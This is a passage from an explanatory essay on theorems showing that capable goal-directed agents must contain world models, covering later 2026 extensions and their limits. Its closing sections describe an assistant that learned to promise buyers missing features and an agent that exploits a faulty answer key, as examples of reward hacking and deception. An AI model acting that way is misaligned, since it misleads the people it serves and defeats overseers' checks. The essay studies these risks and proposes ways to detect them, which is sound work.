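- The agent has at least two possible actions and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states do not change over time.
- The agent can take on any goal that consists of up to *n* steps in order, or a choice between several such sequences. They call *n* the goal depth.
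- For each of these goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

An investigator who knows what the agent would do for each goal can then estimate the probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If *P* is 50% and the agent is perfect, the bound is 10 percentage points at a depth of 51 and 1 point at a depth of 5,001. Longer goals can make up for poor performance. An agent that is only guaranteed to reach a quarter of the best possible success rate has the same 10-point bound at a depth of 201.

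Short-sighted agents, which only want to reach a certain state on their next move, are an exception. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. It makes the same choice between two actions whether their chances of success are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%, just as the delivery van's planner needed only to know which route was quicker. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can use such an agent's choices to work out even a rough probability for any transition between states.

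Rare events are partly exempt too. If an event has a 0.1% chance of happening, the error bound for a perfect agent at a depth of 51 is about 0.6 percentage points, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

In a simulated world with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered a model with low average error even though the agents did not meet the last condition, because every agent failed completely at some goals. The error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

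The theorem weakens Plantinga's claim that behaviour barely constrains belief, at least for a creature with varied, long-term goals, but it does not refute it. Our evidence that people are competent at many tasks comes from the faculties he questions. Richens and colleagues also show only that an agent's policy contains enough information to build a predictive model. They make no claim about whether the agent plans with that model, or about what it knows. A table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem, but few people would say it has beliefs.

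### Extensions in 2026

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that requiring competence at every goal is unrealistic. It proves that for simple agents that respond only to the current state and the goal, any imperfection eventually pushes the failure rate above every fixed limit as goals get longer, because small shortfalls compound. If an agent does 1% worse than the best possible agent at one step, and a goal repeats that step 100 times, its chance of success is only 37% of the best agent's.

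Lu and colleagues therefore look for the transitions that an agent handles well. They prove a tighter bound for these transitions, and in one example, at a depth of 100, it lowers the maximum error from about 5.3% to 0.7%. In a maze, they put a key and a door at transitions that passed their test, and a pen and paper at transitions that failed it. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. The test needs the true probability of each transition, or a good estimate, so investigators can use it to audit an agent in a simulator but not to discover facts they don't already know.

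They also prove that when an agent performs badly at a set of goals, its behaviour would be competent under some false model of the world. Plantinga's argument is strongest for such agents, whose behaviour puts little constraint on their beliefs.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) limits the agent's average failure rate over a set of test goals, rather than its failure rate on every goal, and allows agents to choose partly at random. The agent must still have approximately the right transition probabilities on average. But even an agent that performs perfectly may not know counterfactuals. For example, Paul may know how often tigers follow a man who runs and how often they attack one who stays, without knowing whether the tiger that followed him today would have attacked him if he had stayed.

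Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that cannot see which state they are in, provided that their failure rate is below one half. Above that rate, an agent could toss a coin for every choice and reveal nothing. The result holds even if all states look the same. The agent needs only the relevant probability and some arithmetic to pick the more probable of two outcomes, and it can then complete the goal by wandering at random for as long as necessary. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if delay were penalised. It also fails if the goals concern only what the agent observes.

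*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates that an optimal policy for even a single goal contains *n* log *m* bits of information about the world, where *n* is now the number of states and *m* the number of actions. With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits. A full model of such a world may need 1,900 separate probabilities, so the policy leaves most of the model undetermined.

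### What the goals leave out

Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test. Paul could believe that every tiger is a witch, as long as he expects witches to follow him 60% of the time. The 2024 theorem likewise covers only what influences the agent's success. Richens and colleagues find that an agent needs more causal knowledge to cope with a changed environment than to pursue new goals in the old one. So even if Paul achieved every goal in an unchanging forest, that wouldn't show whether he knows that leopards silence birds. Many engineers would accept these gaps. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that a model only needs to capture the properties that matter for its purpose.

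The theorems also don't imply that an agent will be honest. They treat a statement as one more action, to be chosen if it helps achieve the goal. The shop assistant that learned to promise missing features earned its reward from satisfied buyers. An assistant that pursued their satisfaction over many steps would need to predict their reaction to each claim, and accurate predictions might lead it to lie. Its policy would then contain good information about buyers even though its answers misled them about the products. Truthful answers become necessary only when some of the goals require them and the grader can tell whether the answers are true.

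An agent still needs an accurate model when the reward itself is mistaken. A faulty answer key, for instance, is part of the agent's environment, so an agent that is very good at getting high marks has to predict the key's errors too. As it gets better at predicting them, it earns more reward and gives more wrong answers. Richens and Everitt assume that the measure of success is known, and their proof holds whether or not that measure is what the designers wanted.

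Richens and colleagues suggest that developers might extract an agent's model of the world and use it to check the agent's plans for harm. This could help guard against reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in ways its designers did not intend. They worry about reward hacking most in agents that are good at long-term goals, and their theorem guarantees the most accurate models for those agents. So far the method has worked on a simulated world with 20 states, and they say that larger ones will need more scalable algorithms.
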